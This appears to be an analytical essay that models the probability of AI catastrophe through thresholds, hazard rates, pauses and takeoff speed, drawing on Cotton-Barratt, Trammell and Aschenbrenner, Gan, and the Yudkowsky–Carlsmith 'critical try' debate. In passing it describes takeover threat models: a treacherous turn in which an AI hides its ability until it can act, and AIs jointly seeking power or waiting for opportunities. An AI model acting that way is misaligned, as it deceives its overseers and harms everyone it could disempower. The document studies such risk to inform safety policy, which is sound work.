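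The frameworks also differ from Gan's model by setting separate thresholds for different dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. This is probably an improvement on a single A, because a model can be highly dangerous in one area and not in another. But most frameworks lack an equivalent of c. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. Without such a limit, a company can't calculate how strong the safeguards at each step need to be, and has to judge for itself what is sufficient.

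## Thresholds in safety or capability, known and unknown

Companies chose the thresholds in their frameworks. Some researchers believe that the danger itself also has thresholds, so that a small change in safety or capability could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

People often confuse three claims about thresholds in safety or capability. The first is that alignment is either solved or not, so catastrophe is certain below some level of safety, D, and doesn't happen at or above it. The second is that AI is harmless below some level of capability, A*, and dangerous above it. The third is that a threshold exists but nobody can tell where it is, which is a claim only about what people know.

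Someone could accept one of these claims without the others. For example, they could believe that AI becomes able to take over at a definite level of capability, but that how well safety methods work beyond that level is a matter of degree. Fudenberg and Koh's hazard also combines a threshold with gradual change, because it can jump when capability passes the safety line and then keep rising.

### How uncertainty smooths a threshold

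Suppose that developers deploy a system with safety S, and that they need D. If everyone knows D, P is 1 when S is below D and 0 otherwise. If nobody knows D, a modeller can describe the uncertainty with a cumulative distribution G, where G(S) is the probability that D is no greater than S. A catastrophe happens only if D is greater than S, so

P = 1 − G(S).

Catastrophe is still certain if safety work falls short of a single threshold, and avoided otherwise. Because nobody knows where that threshold is, the probability of catastrophe, P, falls gradually as safety, S, rises.

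Owen Cotton-Barratt developed this idea to help decide which research to fund. His *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) considers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. It assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, where spending D solves the problem and spending any less achieves nothing.

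If people don't know even the order of magnitude of D, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort within some plausible range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. This is a log-uniform distribution. If the range runs from x to y, then

G(S) = ln(S/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the range covers ten doublings, from 1 unit of safety work to 1,024. Each doubling removes 10 percentage points of risk, so P is 90 percent at 2 units, 50 percent at 32 and 10 percent at 512. Going from 60 to 50 percent takes 16 more units of work, but going from 10 percent to zero takes 512 more.

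These figures represent ignorance about how hard alignment is, not an estimate of it. Cotton-Barratt's proposed rough test for not knowing D's order of magnitude is that, for any X, D should have at most a 30 percent chance of lying between X and 10X. The ten-doubling range narrowly fails, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so D has a 33 percent chance of falling within it. People who know more should use a different curve. If the routine part of the work takes at least 1,000 units, nobody should expect success with less. If there is a 20 percent chance that no amount of work is enough, P can't fall below 20 percent, and each doubling lowers it by only 8 percentage points.

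Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. If S₀ units of work have not been enough, the probability that S units won't be enough is (S₀/S)^α. When α is 1, each doubling of work halves the risk, just as doubling S halves the hazard in Gan's model.

A modeller can read any risk function that falls from 1 to 0 as uncertainty about a sharp threshold, so a gradual curve is not evidence that alignment comes in degrees. Armstrong and colleagues' P = 1 − S follows if the required safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Tan's e^(−rT) follows if the required research time has an exponential distribution.

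The two readings give different total risks once developers deploy many systems. Suppose P is 20 percent for each of ten similar systems. If the risk comes from one unknown threshold, current methods are good enough either for all ten or for none, and the total risk is 20 percent. If the risks are independent, the total is 89 percent.

Researchers who keep working without success should also revise their beliefs. In the ten-doubling example, if the first five doublings fail, only five remain, and the next one has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, up from 10. But this requires researchers to recognise success, which is easy with a fusion reactor and may not be with alignment. P = 1 − G(S) describes developers who deploy without knowing whether they have done enough. If they could recognise success, they could wait for it, and P would be zero unless a rival pressured them to deploy sooner.

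Alignment may also consist of many problems. In a follow-up essay, *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, in which researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved ones. They solve 58 problems with 1,000 units of work and 81 with 2,000. If each problem contributes a small share of the risk, progress is gradual, and Cotton-Barratt argues that such fields tend to give roughly logarithmic returns. But if a single unsolved problem is enough to cause catastrophe, P is 100 percent after either amount of work. The field then has a single threshold, which researchers reach when they solve the last problem.

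### Crossing a line in capability

Now suppose that the threshold is in capability, and that catastrophe follows as soon as A reaches A*. Let F(A) be the probability that A* is no greater than A. If AI has safely reached A₀, then A* must be higher, so the chance of catastrophe in going on to A₁ is

P = (F(A₁) − F(A₀)) / (1 − F(A₀)).

This formula doesn't include time, so the risk depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. This makes it a step hazard, a danger that comes from advancing to more capable AI and ends if capability stops rising.

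Suppose A* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The table compares this threshold with a hazard rate of 0.02 × A per year as capability rises steadily from 0 to 5.

| Path of capability | P with an unknown threshold | P with a hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 5 in one year | 50% | 5% |
| Reaches 5 in ten years | 50% | 39% |
| Reaches 5 in ten years, then stays there for ten | 50% | 78% |

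Environmental economists have studied this difference for decades, because lakes, fisheries and climates can also collapse suddenly. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) distinguishes models in which pollution triggers a collapse by crossing an unknown threshold from models in which the collapse comes at random, with some hazard rate. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) models an irreversible catastrophe with a hazard rate that never falls, and may rise, as pollution becomes more concentrated.

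*Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* (Tsur and Zemel, 2004) shows that the best policy can be quite different in the two cases. In its model, a manager uses up a resource that wildlife also needs, such as the water in a lake. If the ecosystem collapses at a fixed but unknown water level, the manager can avoid all risk by never letting the lake fall below its lowest level so far. Over a range of levels, the best policy is then to keep the lake where it is, because letting it fall further is too risky and refilling it would mean using less water without making the ecosystem any safer.

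If the collapse instead depends partly on chance events, such as bad weather or an outbreak of disease, no level is completely safe. A fuller lake is less likely to collapse, so the range shrinks to a single best level, and a manager who starts below it should let the lake refill. The same distinction applies to AI. Developers who face an unknown threshold gain nothing by going back to weaker models, because they have already learned that the current ones are safe. If the hazard rate instead rises with capability, going back makes them safer.

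A hazard rate can also make a planner less cautious. De Zeeuw and Zemel explain that if a collapse would destroy everything of value, a constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The planner pollutes more because there is less of a future to protect. If the hazard rises with pollution, the planner may pollute more or less. With an unknown threshold, the planner can still prevent a collapse by stopping.

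People can also draw opposite lessons from having survived so far. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes a climate model by Lemoine and Traeger in which the threshold temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere up to a ceiling. Each bit of warming without a disaster shows that the current temperature is safe, but makes the next bit riskier. Similarly, in the AI example, going from 0 to 1 carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, going from 5 to 6 carries 20 percent, and going from 9 to 10 carries 100 percent.

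Gerlagh and Liski, whose model Li and colleagues also describe, instead assume that there may be no danger at all. If the chance of no danger is 50 percent, and the risk is otherwise a constant 10 percent a year, then ten years without a disaster lower the probability that there is a danger from 50 to 26 percent. The same decade without a disaster can therefore justify more caution or less, depending on what people thought possible beforehand.

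Tsur and Zemel assume that an ecosystem collapses as soon as the resource falls to the unknown threshold. But an AI that had become able to take over might wait, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, so an uneventful period wouldn't prove that the current level was safe. Suppose that capability rises by 1 unit a year and that the consequences of crossing A* take two years to appear. If A reaches 5 without incident, developers know only that A* is above 3. There is a 2 in 7 chance, about 29 percent, that they have already crossed it, and stopping at 5 doesn't remove that risk.

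An AI beyond the threshold also needn't cause a catastrophe if developers have made it safe enough. If the thresholds in capability and safety are both unknown and independent of each other, then

P = F(A) × (1 − G(S)).

Setting A = 5 and S = 64 in the two examples gives P = 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. At A = 10, P is 40 percent. Doubling S lowers P by 5 percentage points at A = 5 and by 10 points at A = 10, so safety work is worth more when AI is more likely to be dangerous. If more capable AI is also harder to align, P rises faster with capability than this formula implies.

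### What one more unit of safety is worth

If everyone knows that the required level of safety is 100, raising S from 40 to 60 doesn't change P, and neither does raising it from 110 to 130. Raising S from 99 to 100 removes the entire risk. Li and colleagues report a similar argument by the economist Karl-Göran Mäler about resilience, an ecosystem's capacity to withstand shocks. A little more resilience is worth nothing under perfect knowledge and control, because it doesn't affect whether the ecosystem collapses, but it generally has some value under uncertainty.

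The early units of safety count as long as researchers reach 100 before deployment. A developer who knows the threshold should therefore either reach it before deploying or not deploy.

When the threshold is unknown, one more unit of safety reduces risk by about the probability density of D at the current S. In the ten-doubling example, that density is 1/(6.93 × S), because ln 1,024 is about 6.93. One more unit therefore removes about 1.4 percentage points of risk at S = 10, but only 0.14 at S = 100. A 10 percent increase in S removes about 1.4 points at either level.

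Safety work looks most valuable to people who think the threshold is close. Someone confident that current methods are already good enough and someone confident that a solution is a century away will both see little point in another year of research, though they disagree completely about P. Showing that alignment is extremely hard is therefore not enough to justify more safety research, and may be a better argument for not building the AI.

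When the safety threshold is uncertain, developers who want to keep P at or below 10 percent need an S that has a 90 percent chance of being enough, which is 512 units in the ten-doubling example. A limit of 1 percent requires about 955 units. The stricter limit requires less than twice as much safety only because the threshold in the example cannot exceed 1,024 units. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1, it would require ten times as much. The safety needed to meet a strict limit therefore depends heavily on guesses about how hard alignment could be in the worst case.

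### The "one critical try" argument

All three claims about thresholds come together in the argument that developers will get only one critical try at aligning a very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refers to a "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and defends the idea at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

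1. At some point, AI becomes capable enough to kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tries.
2. From then on, people are safe only if it doesn't try.
3. If it tries and succeeds, nobody gets to correct the mistake.
4. Developers can practise only on AI that is too weak to do this, and methods that work on weak AI may fail on strong AI.
5. At least one fatal flaw will probably remain when AI reaches that point, so the first attempt will probably fail.

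In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith doubts that step 1 of the argument is inevitable for any single AI. If power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving, perhaps no AI will ever be able to take over alone. It is harder to prevent a group of AIs from gaining this ability together. Defending against a superhuman AI hacker may require another superhuman AI, which could join the attacker. AIs might not even need to coordinate, since a war or other crisis could give many of them a reason to seek power at about the same time. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when AI capability has reached the critical threshold.

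Step 2 follows from step 1, and step 3 is true of any extinction risk, but neither makes failure likely. Carlsmith compares the situation to sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, but the water is almost certainly safe.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Yudkowsky's essay supports that step with examples such as the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that stopped transmitting three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. And they understood the probe's physics far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. Yudkowsky also compares testing weak AI to lending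 someone ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion.

Carlsmith's counterexample is the moon landing, which shows that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by learning enough from safer attempts. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also expects developers to learn a lot from trial and error. Yudkowsky accepts that they will learn something but doubts that it will be enough. Historical examples can't settle this, partly because they support both sides. Yudkowsky also cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940, but as another commenter replies, Germany also had only one try and succeeded.

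Extra time bears mainly on step 5. If developers are certain to miss at least one fatal flaw however long they test weaker systems, more time for testing is useless. But that is a very strong claim. Time helps as long as there is some chance that developers can find the last fatal flaw before AI becomes powerful enough to exploit it. Let u be the probability that at least one fatal flaw is impossible to find by testing weaker AI. If there is no such flaw, let G(T) be the probability that T years are enough to find and fix the rest. Then

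P = u + (1 − u) × (1 − G(T)).

Suppose two more years raise G from 30 to 60 percent. If u is 30 percent, P falls from 79 to 58 percent. If u is 90 percent, P falls only from 97 to 94 percent. More time helps far less when u is high, and testing alone can never bring P below u.

A pessimist could reply that u is close to 1, because it would be surprising if there were no hidden flaws. If such flaws arise independently and the expected number is 3, the chance of having none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. But this reply applies only to flaws that researchers look for by trial and error. Even if a flaw never shows in a weak AI's behaviour, they might detect it by inspecting the AI's internal workings or predict it from a better theory. *AGI Ruin* doesn't claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. If the worst flaws appear only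 in strong AI, an extra year of testing weak AI may achieve much less than a year spent on theory or on tools for inspecting models.

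## Risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress

Extra time lets developers find more flaws in their AI, but it also prolongs exposure to any risk from the AI they have already built. Whether delay makes the world safer therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from having powerful AI or from building more powerful AI.

Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*. A state hazard is the danger of having AI of a given capability in the world. It builds up with time, so two years at one level add twice as much cumulative hazard as one year. A step hazard is the danger of advancing to more capable AI, and it builds up with the capability gained. Gan compares the two to the dangers of a climbing expedition, where each day spent high up adds risk and so does each stretch climbed. A climber resting on a ledge is still exposed to storms but avoids the risk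 of falling while climbing further.

### Adding up hazard by capability level

Let v be the speed of progress, dA/dt, which is the capability gained per unit of time. Let h(A) be the state hazard per year at capability A, and k(A) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The hazard rate is then

λ = h(A) + k(A) × v.

To compare a fast path with a slow one that covers the same levels of capability, it is easier to add up λ over levels than over time. Capability takes a time dt = dA/v to cross a small range dA. Substituting this into H = ∫ λ dt gives

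H = ∫ h(A)/v dA + ∫ k(A) dA.

Doubling the speed v halves the state hazard from each level, because the world spends half as long there. The step term doesn't contain v, so it stays the same. At double speed, the step hazard per year is twice as high but lasts half as long.

Suppose capability rises from 0 to 10, with h = 0.01 × A per year and k = 0.05.

| Time taken | State hazard | Step hazard | P |
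|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.00 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Almost none | 0 | 0.50 | 39% |

These figures hold safety fixed at each level of capability, so they leave out any extra safety research that a slower path allows.

### When only the level of technology matters

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a pure state hazard, which depends only on the level of technology, A. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, the hazard rose with total consumption instead. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that Thorstad objected that growing technology, rather than growing consumption, plausibly drives the worst risks.

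With a pure state hazard, faster progress can't increase the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Suppose the hazard is now 0.1 percent a year, will climb steadily to 0.3 percent over the next 50 years, and will later fall towards zero. If technology jumped forward 50 years overnight, the world would skip 50 years at an average hazard of 0.2 percent, which removes 0.1 from the cumulative hazard. The annual hazard would triple at once, so people at the time might well conclude that they were in more danger, even though the long-run risk had fallen. If the hazard never falls fast enough for survival to be possible, the jump doesn't change the long-run risk, because catastrophe is certain either way.

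Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe the reverse case, in which a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower for a while, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were reset enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

The argument requires a lasting lead in technology. A temporary lead only replaces the hazard at one level of technology with the hazard at another for a while, which could raise or lower the total risk. Everything that affects the hazard also has to speed up together, so the argument can fail if, for example, safety improves with calendar time instead of with technology. The argument also gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe.

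### A society that buys more safety as it gets richer

To supply such a reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard is

λ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that the planner permits. This share replaces the safety goods in Aschenbrenner's 2020 function, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out. Actual consumption is A × x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society can become safer without becoming poorer. With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and the planner halves x, consumption stays the same and the hazard halves.

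How much the planner gives up depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total benefit has an upper limit. In that case, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, society puts a growing share of its resources into safety as it gets richer. The hazard eventually falls exponentially, and the world has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy.

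In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. Year 0 is 1949 and year 75 is the present, when the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard keeps rising until about year 100, when the planner starts to restrict consumption, and then declines. The probability of surviving indefinitely from year 75 is about 65 percent. They find it unappealing that the planner gives up nothing for safety while the hazard is rising, and note that a small change to the formula would fix this without affecting the long run.

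They then suppose that technology jumps forward ten years in year 75. During the skipped decade, the hazard would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year, so the jump removes

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, taken from 0 to 10, or about 0.011

from cumulative hazard. This multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65 percent by about 0.7 percentage points.

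That is a small gain from skipping a decade of history, because most of the danger in the simulation comes later. A permanent slowdown can do much more harm. Under the paper's formulas, if technology grew only in proportion to t⁴ instead of exponentially, the hazard would fall so slowly that catastrophe would be certain. With these settings, survival requires growth faster than t⁵.

The ten-year jump itself adds no danger, because the hazard depends on the level of technology, not on how it was reached. This assumption is hard to accept for AI, where many people's worst fear is close to a decade of progress happening overnight.

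### When speed itself is dangerous

To allow for danger from development, which they call transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard:

λ = c × A^α × v^ζ × x^β.

The new exponent, ζ (zeta), is the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to speed. If ζ is 0, the hazard is again a pure state hazard. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate.

Suppose first that policy is fixed, so that x doesn't respond to speed. Summing over levels of capability means dividing by v as before, so

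H = ∫ c × A^α × x^β × v^(ζ−1) dA.

Faster progress lowers cumulative hazard if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of a path that initially has H = 0.5 and therefore a P of 39 percent.

| ζ | Effect on H | New P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves | 22% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 30% |
| 1 | None | 39% |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% | 51% |
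| 2 | Doubles | 63% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner place two models by Charles Jones, a 2016 "Russian roulette" model of technological progress and a 2024 model of AI risk, at ζ = 1. Both also have α = −1, so with x fixed at 1 the hazard is c × v/A, a constant times the percentage growth rate of technology. Every doubling of technology is then equally dangerous, whether it takes a year or a century. The cumulative hazard of going from A₀ to A₁ is c × ln(A₁/A₀). If c is 0.1, a tenfold increase in technology gives a P of about 21 percent, however long it takes.

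Jones's models address how far technology should advance, since the speed of the advance doesn't affect the risk. If γ is above 1, the planner stops at some finite level of technology, because further consumption is no longer worth the additional risk.

Whenever ζ is above 0, stopping permanently is the safest choice in this model, because the hazard is zero when the speed v is zero. But if ζ is between 0 and 1, slowing down raises the cumulative hazard over the same range of capability. With ζ = 0.5, for example, cutting the speed to a quarter doubles it. Both results hold because a world that slows down still eventually reaches every dangerous level of capability, while a world that stops never reaches the next one. An argument for permanently halting AI development therefore does not necessarily support slowing it.

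### How policy moves the cutoff

If policy is fixed, the cutoff between helpful and harmful acceleration is ζ = 1. A planner who responds to faster progress by demanding more safety can raise this cutoff.

Once the planner has started to restrict consumption, the best x balances the benefit of slightly more consumption against the added danger. In the model, this makes x proportional to v^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)) at a given level of technology, as long as the acceleration is too brief to change the value of the future. Substituting this into the hazard and dividing by v gives a hazard per unit of technology proportional to

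v^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) − 1).

Acceleration lowers the risk when this exponent is negative, which means when

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

A larger γ lowers the cutoff, because people then mind losing consumption so much that the planner gives up only a little more of it when progress speeds up. With β = 2, the cutoff is 5 if γ is 1.5, and 3 if γ is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if γ is at most 2 and α is at least −1, acceleration lowers risk in every case where long-run survival is possible without giving up nearly all consumption.

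The effect of faster progress on risk depends on how strongly policy responds. With β = 2, γ = 1.5 and ζ = 1.5, doubling the speed of progress raises the hazard per unit of technology by 41 percent if policy stays fixed. Under the best policy, the hazard falls by 38 percent, but only because the planner cuts consumption by 34 percent for as long as the faster progress lasts. It is very hard to imagine any government imposing such a cut because AI companies had doubled their pace.

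Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result depends on good policy, and that acceleration can raise the risk if policy is bad enough. They also cite an argument by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. Shulman's objection about rivalry between countries, from the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also applies here.

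One can adapt the formula to imperfect policy. If x falls by r percent for each 1 percent increase in speed, the cutoff is 1 + βr. With β = 2 and a weak response of r = 0.1, it is 1.2. If faster progress instead makes competitors drop precautions, r is negative. At r = −0.1 the cutoff is 0.8, so acceleration would be harmful even in Jones's case of ζ = 1. Even with an ideal planner, the cutoff stays at 1 until the planner starts to restrict consumption. In the main simulation that is still decades away, so on the same timetable the cutoff for a brief acceleration today would be 1.

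In the model, safety also requires unusually little sacrifice during fast progress, because one cut in consumption protects against every experiment under way. Suppose β is close to 1 and halving x halves the risk from each of two experiments. If they happen one after the other, society has to halve its consumption for two periods, but if they happen together, one period is enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is reasonable for some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory needs. AI safety includes both kinds of measure, since a better method for detecting deception could help with many models, while each new model needs its own staff and time for testing.

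In their model, the future is safe because policy becomes ever stricter, and they don't present any of this as a case against regulation. For AI in 2026, where competition is strong and precautions are largely up to companies, the cutoff of 1 for fixed policy seems a better guide than the cutoff for optimal policy.

### The safest speed

According to the December 2025 version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an intermediate speed of progress is safest if the world faces both state and step hazards and the step hazard has a ζ above 1. The speed that minimises risk can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer version adds that this speed may easily be high, and that below it, faster development raises consumption without adding to cumulative risk.

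A simple case is λ = h + k × v², with constant h and k, so that ζ is 2 for the step hazard. Dividing by v gives the hazard per unit of capability, h/v + k × v, which is lowest at v = √(h/k). If h = 0.02 and k = 0.005, the safest speed is 2 units a year, and advancing 10 units at that speed gives a P of 18 percent. P rises to 22 percent at half or double that speed, and to 35 percent at a quarter or four times that speed.

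Progress in safety can change the safest speed. If developers make existing systems four times safer but don't make building new ones any safer, h falls to 0.005 and the safest speed halves to 1 unit a year, because waiting is less dangerous. If safety work instead reduces both hazards by the same proportion, the safest speed doesn't change.

### What a pause does

Gan combines both kinds of hazard with safety knowledge:

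λ = (h(A) + k(A) × v) × e^(−s).

The step hazard here is proportional to speed, v (ζ = 1), so it disappears as soon as a pause brings v to zero. The state hazard, h(A) × e^(−s), continues during the pause but declines as researchers add to safety knowledge, s. After the pause, the extra safety knowledge lowers both hazards.

In Gan's scenario, the hazard from time and the hazard from progress are equal throughout full-speed development. A lab that pauses just before the end therefore cuts its total hazard from 1.20 a month to 0.60. If it stayed paused at that level for a month, the chance of catastrophe would still be 45 percent. A lab that pauses at the beginning faces a hazard from time of only 0.002 a month.

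If the lab later resumes the same path at the same pace, a short pause lowers cumulative hazard, per month of waiting, by about

m × (hazard still ahead) − (current state hazard),

where m is the amount that a month of research adds to s. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. With safety research at its usual share of compute, the value of a pause turns negative at month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. If the lab moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, this happens at month 16.7. If all compute goes to customers, it happens at month 14.8.

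Gan also considers the case in which safety research achieves nothing, so slowing down only adds months of state hazard. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which extends development from 18 to 30 months, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points from a baseline of 75 percent. Requiring the lab to do its research with AI models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end of development, when the state hazard is highest.

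A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later moves through the most dangerous capability levels faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but moving faster later removes 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability.

This benefit depends on ζ being 1 for the step hazard. Gan notes that if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk. This is the worry about "overhang", unused compute that allows a sudden burst of progress later. To estimate the effect from Gan's formulas, suppose the step hazard rises with the square of speed but matches Gan's figure at every level on the full-speed path. The catch-up then adds about 0.29 to the step hazard, and the same pause raises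 the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent. A lab could avoid this by resuming at its old pace instead of using all its new compute.

### Which real dangers fit which kind

Misuse of deployed models is mostly a state hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* explains that a model in use can repeatedly be misused or act against its developers' intentions, so each month adds risk. The risk also depends on how much the model is used. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* argues that danger comes from implementing technologies, not from knowing about them. A company that hosts a model can end much of this hazard by switching it off, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

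A state hazard can also change while capability stays the same, although h(A) implies that it depends on capability alone. The hazard rises if criminals find new uses for an old model, and falls if defenders fix the weaknesses that the model exploits.

Training a stronger model is better described as a step hazard, because nobody knows the model's properties beforehand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Delayed effects can fit either type of hazard. If training produces a misaligned AI that is bound to take over eventually, the risk came from the step, even if the takeover happens years later. But if the AI needs an opportunity, such as a careless operator or a war, each month gives it another chance, and the danger after training behaves like a state hazard. A pause would do nothing about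 the first kind of AI unless researchers used the time to detect it, and it would give the second kind more opportunities.

A ζ above 1 is most plausible when developers take several untested steps at once. Developers normally use what they learn from one model to make the next one safer. If they start the next model before testing the last, they lose that benefit and may repeat the same mistake. New systems could also interact in untested ways, and people have less time to notice warning signs.

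Suppose a company can properly review one new model a month. Each reviewed model carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, and each unreviewed model carries 1 percent. Up to one model a month, speed doesn't affect the risk per model, so ζ is 1. At two models a month, half go unreviewed and the average risk per model rises to 0.55 percent. Doubling the speed therefore makes the monthly risk 11 times as high, which corresponds to a ζ of about 3.5. Going from two models a month to four raises the average risk only to 0.775 percent, for a ζ of about 1.5. At very high speeds, almost no model gets a review, and ζ approaches 1 again.

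A constant ζ, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, would not capture this pattern. In the example, slowing down reduces the risk per model only until reviewers can keep up. With enough reviewers to check two models a month, a pace of two a month would carry the same risk per model as one a month does now.

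## How the choice of function changes what a model says about takeoff speed

A modeller can test whether a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one by running both through each risk function. In this example, log capability, a, rises steadily from 0 to 4 in both takeoffs, so capability grows about 55-fold. Log safety, s, starts at 0 in both. The slow takeoff lasts four years and the fast one lasts one.

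The answer also depends on what makes safety grow. Calendar-driven safety grows with time, here by 0.5 a year. It describes work that takes a certain number of months however good the AI is, such as watching how people use a new model or negotiating a treaty. Capability-driven safety grows with capability, here by 0.5 for each unit of a. It describes work that better AI can do or speed up, such as searching a model for hidden flaws.

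The slow takeoff gains one unit of a per year, so it ends at s = 2 whether safety is calendar-driven or capability-driven. The fast takeoff also ends at s = 2 if safety is capability-driven, but at s = 0.5 if it is calendar-driven.

Each function below has a constant or range that makes P exactly 50 percent in the slow takeoff. The 50 percent is arbitrary, and the comparison only shows how P changes when the takeoff speeds up.

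### From four years to one

The first calculation uses calendar-driven safety and the gap form, P = 1 − e^(−k(A − S)), evaluated at the end of takeoff. In the slow case, A − S = e^4 − e^2, or about 47.2. For P to be 50 percent, k × 47.2 = ln 2, so k is about 0.0147. In the fast case, S is only e^0.5, so the gap is about 52.9, and the same k gives a P of 54 percent.

For the ratio form, let r be the final value of A/S and let P = r/(r + c). The slow takeoff ends with r = e^2, or about 7.4, so c must also be 7.4 for P to equal 50 percent. The fast takeoff ends with r = e^3.5, or about 33.1, which gives P = 33.1/40.5, or 82 percent.

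If the safety threshold is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere from s = 0 to s = 4, the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − s/4, which is 50 percent at s = 2 and 87.5 percent at s = 0.5.

A requirement that rises with A can give the same probabilities. Suppose developers need S to be at least A^n, where n is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In logarithms, they need s to be at least n × a. The ratio s/a stays at 0.5 in the slow takeoff and 0.125 in the fast one, so P is again 50 and 87.5 percent, respectively.

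The hazard rates require adding up danger along the way. For a state hazard of λ = c × e^(a − s), the exponent a − s grows by 0.5 a year in the slow takeoff, so

H = c × (e^2 − 1)/0.5 = 12.78c.

Setting this equal to ln 2 gives c = 0.0542. In the fast takeoff, a − s grows by 3.5 over the single year, so

H = c × (e^3.5 − 1)/3.5 = 9.18c = 0.498,

and P is 39 percent. The final hazard is much higher than in the slow case, but the danger lasts a quarter as long.

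A step hazard multiplies the same expression by the speed of a. The speed is 1 in the slow takeoff, so c stays at 0.0542. The speed is 4 in the fast takeoff, so H = 4 × 0.498 = 1.99 and P is 86 percent.

When capability drives safety, both takeoffs pass through the same combinations of a and s, and only the time spent at each one differs. The one-shot functions and the step hazard therefore still give a probability of 50 percent. The state hazard falls to a quarter, H = 0.173, so P is 16 percent.

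The table adds two more functions. One depends on safety alone, with P = e^(−ks), and the other has an unknown threshold in capability, equally likely to lie anywhere from a = 0 to a = 8.

| Risk function | P in the fast takeoff, calendar-driven safety | P in the fast takeoff, capability-driven safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 84% | 50% |
| Gap | 54% | 50% |
| Ratio | 82% | 50% |
| Rising requirement, unknown exponent | 87.5% | 50% |
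| Unknown threshold in safety | 87.5% | 50% |
| Unknown threshold in capability | 50% | 50% |
| State hazard | 39% | 16% |
| Step hazard | 86% | 50% |

People who agree on how fast AI will advance could use these numbers to argue that a fast takeoff is far more dangerous than a slow one, about as dangerous, or much less dangerous.

The directions of these changes don't depend on the 50 percent baseline. If we instead choose each constant so that P is 10 percent in the slow takeoff with calendar-driven safety, then in the fast takeoff P is 11 percent for the gap, 33 percent for the ratio, 26 percent for the step hazard and 7 percent for the state hazard.

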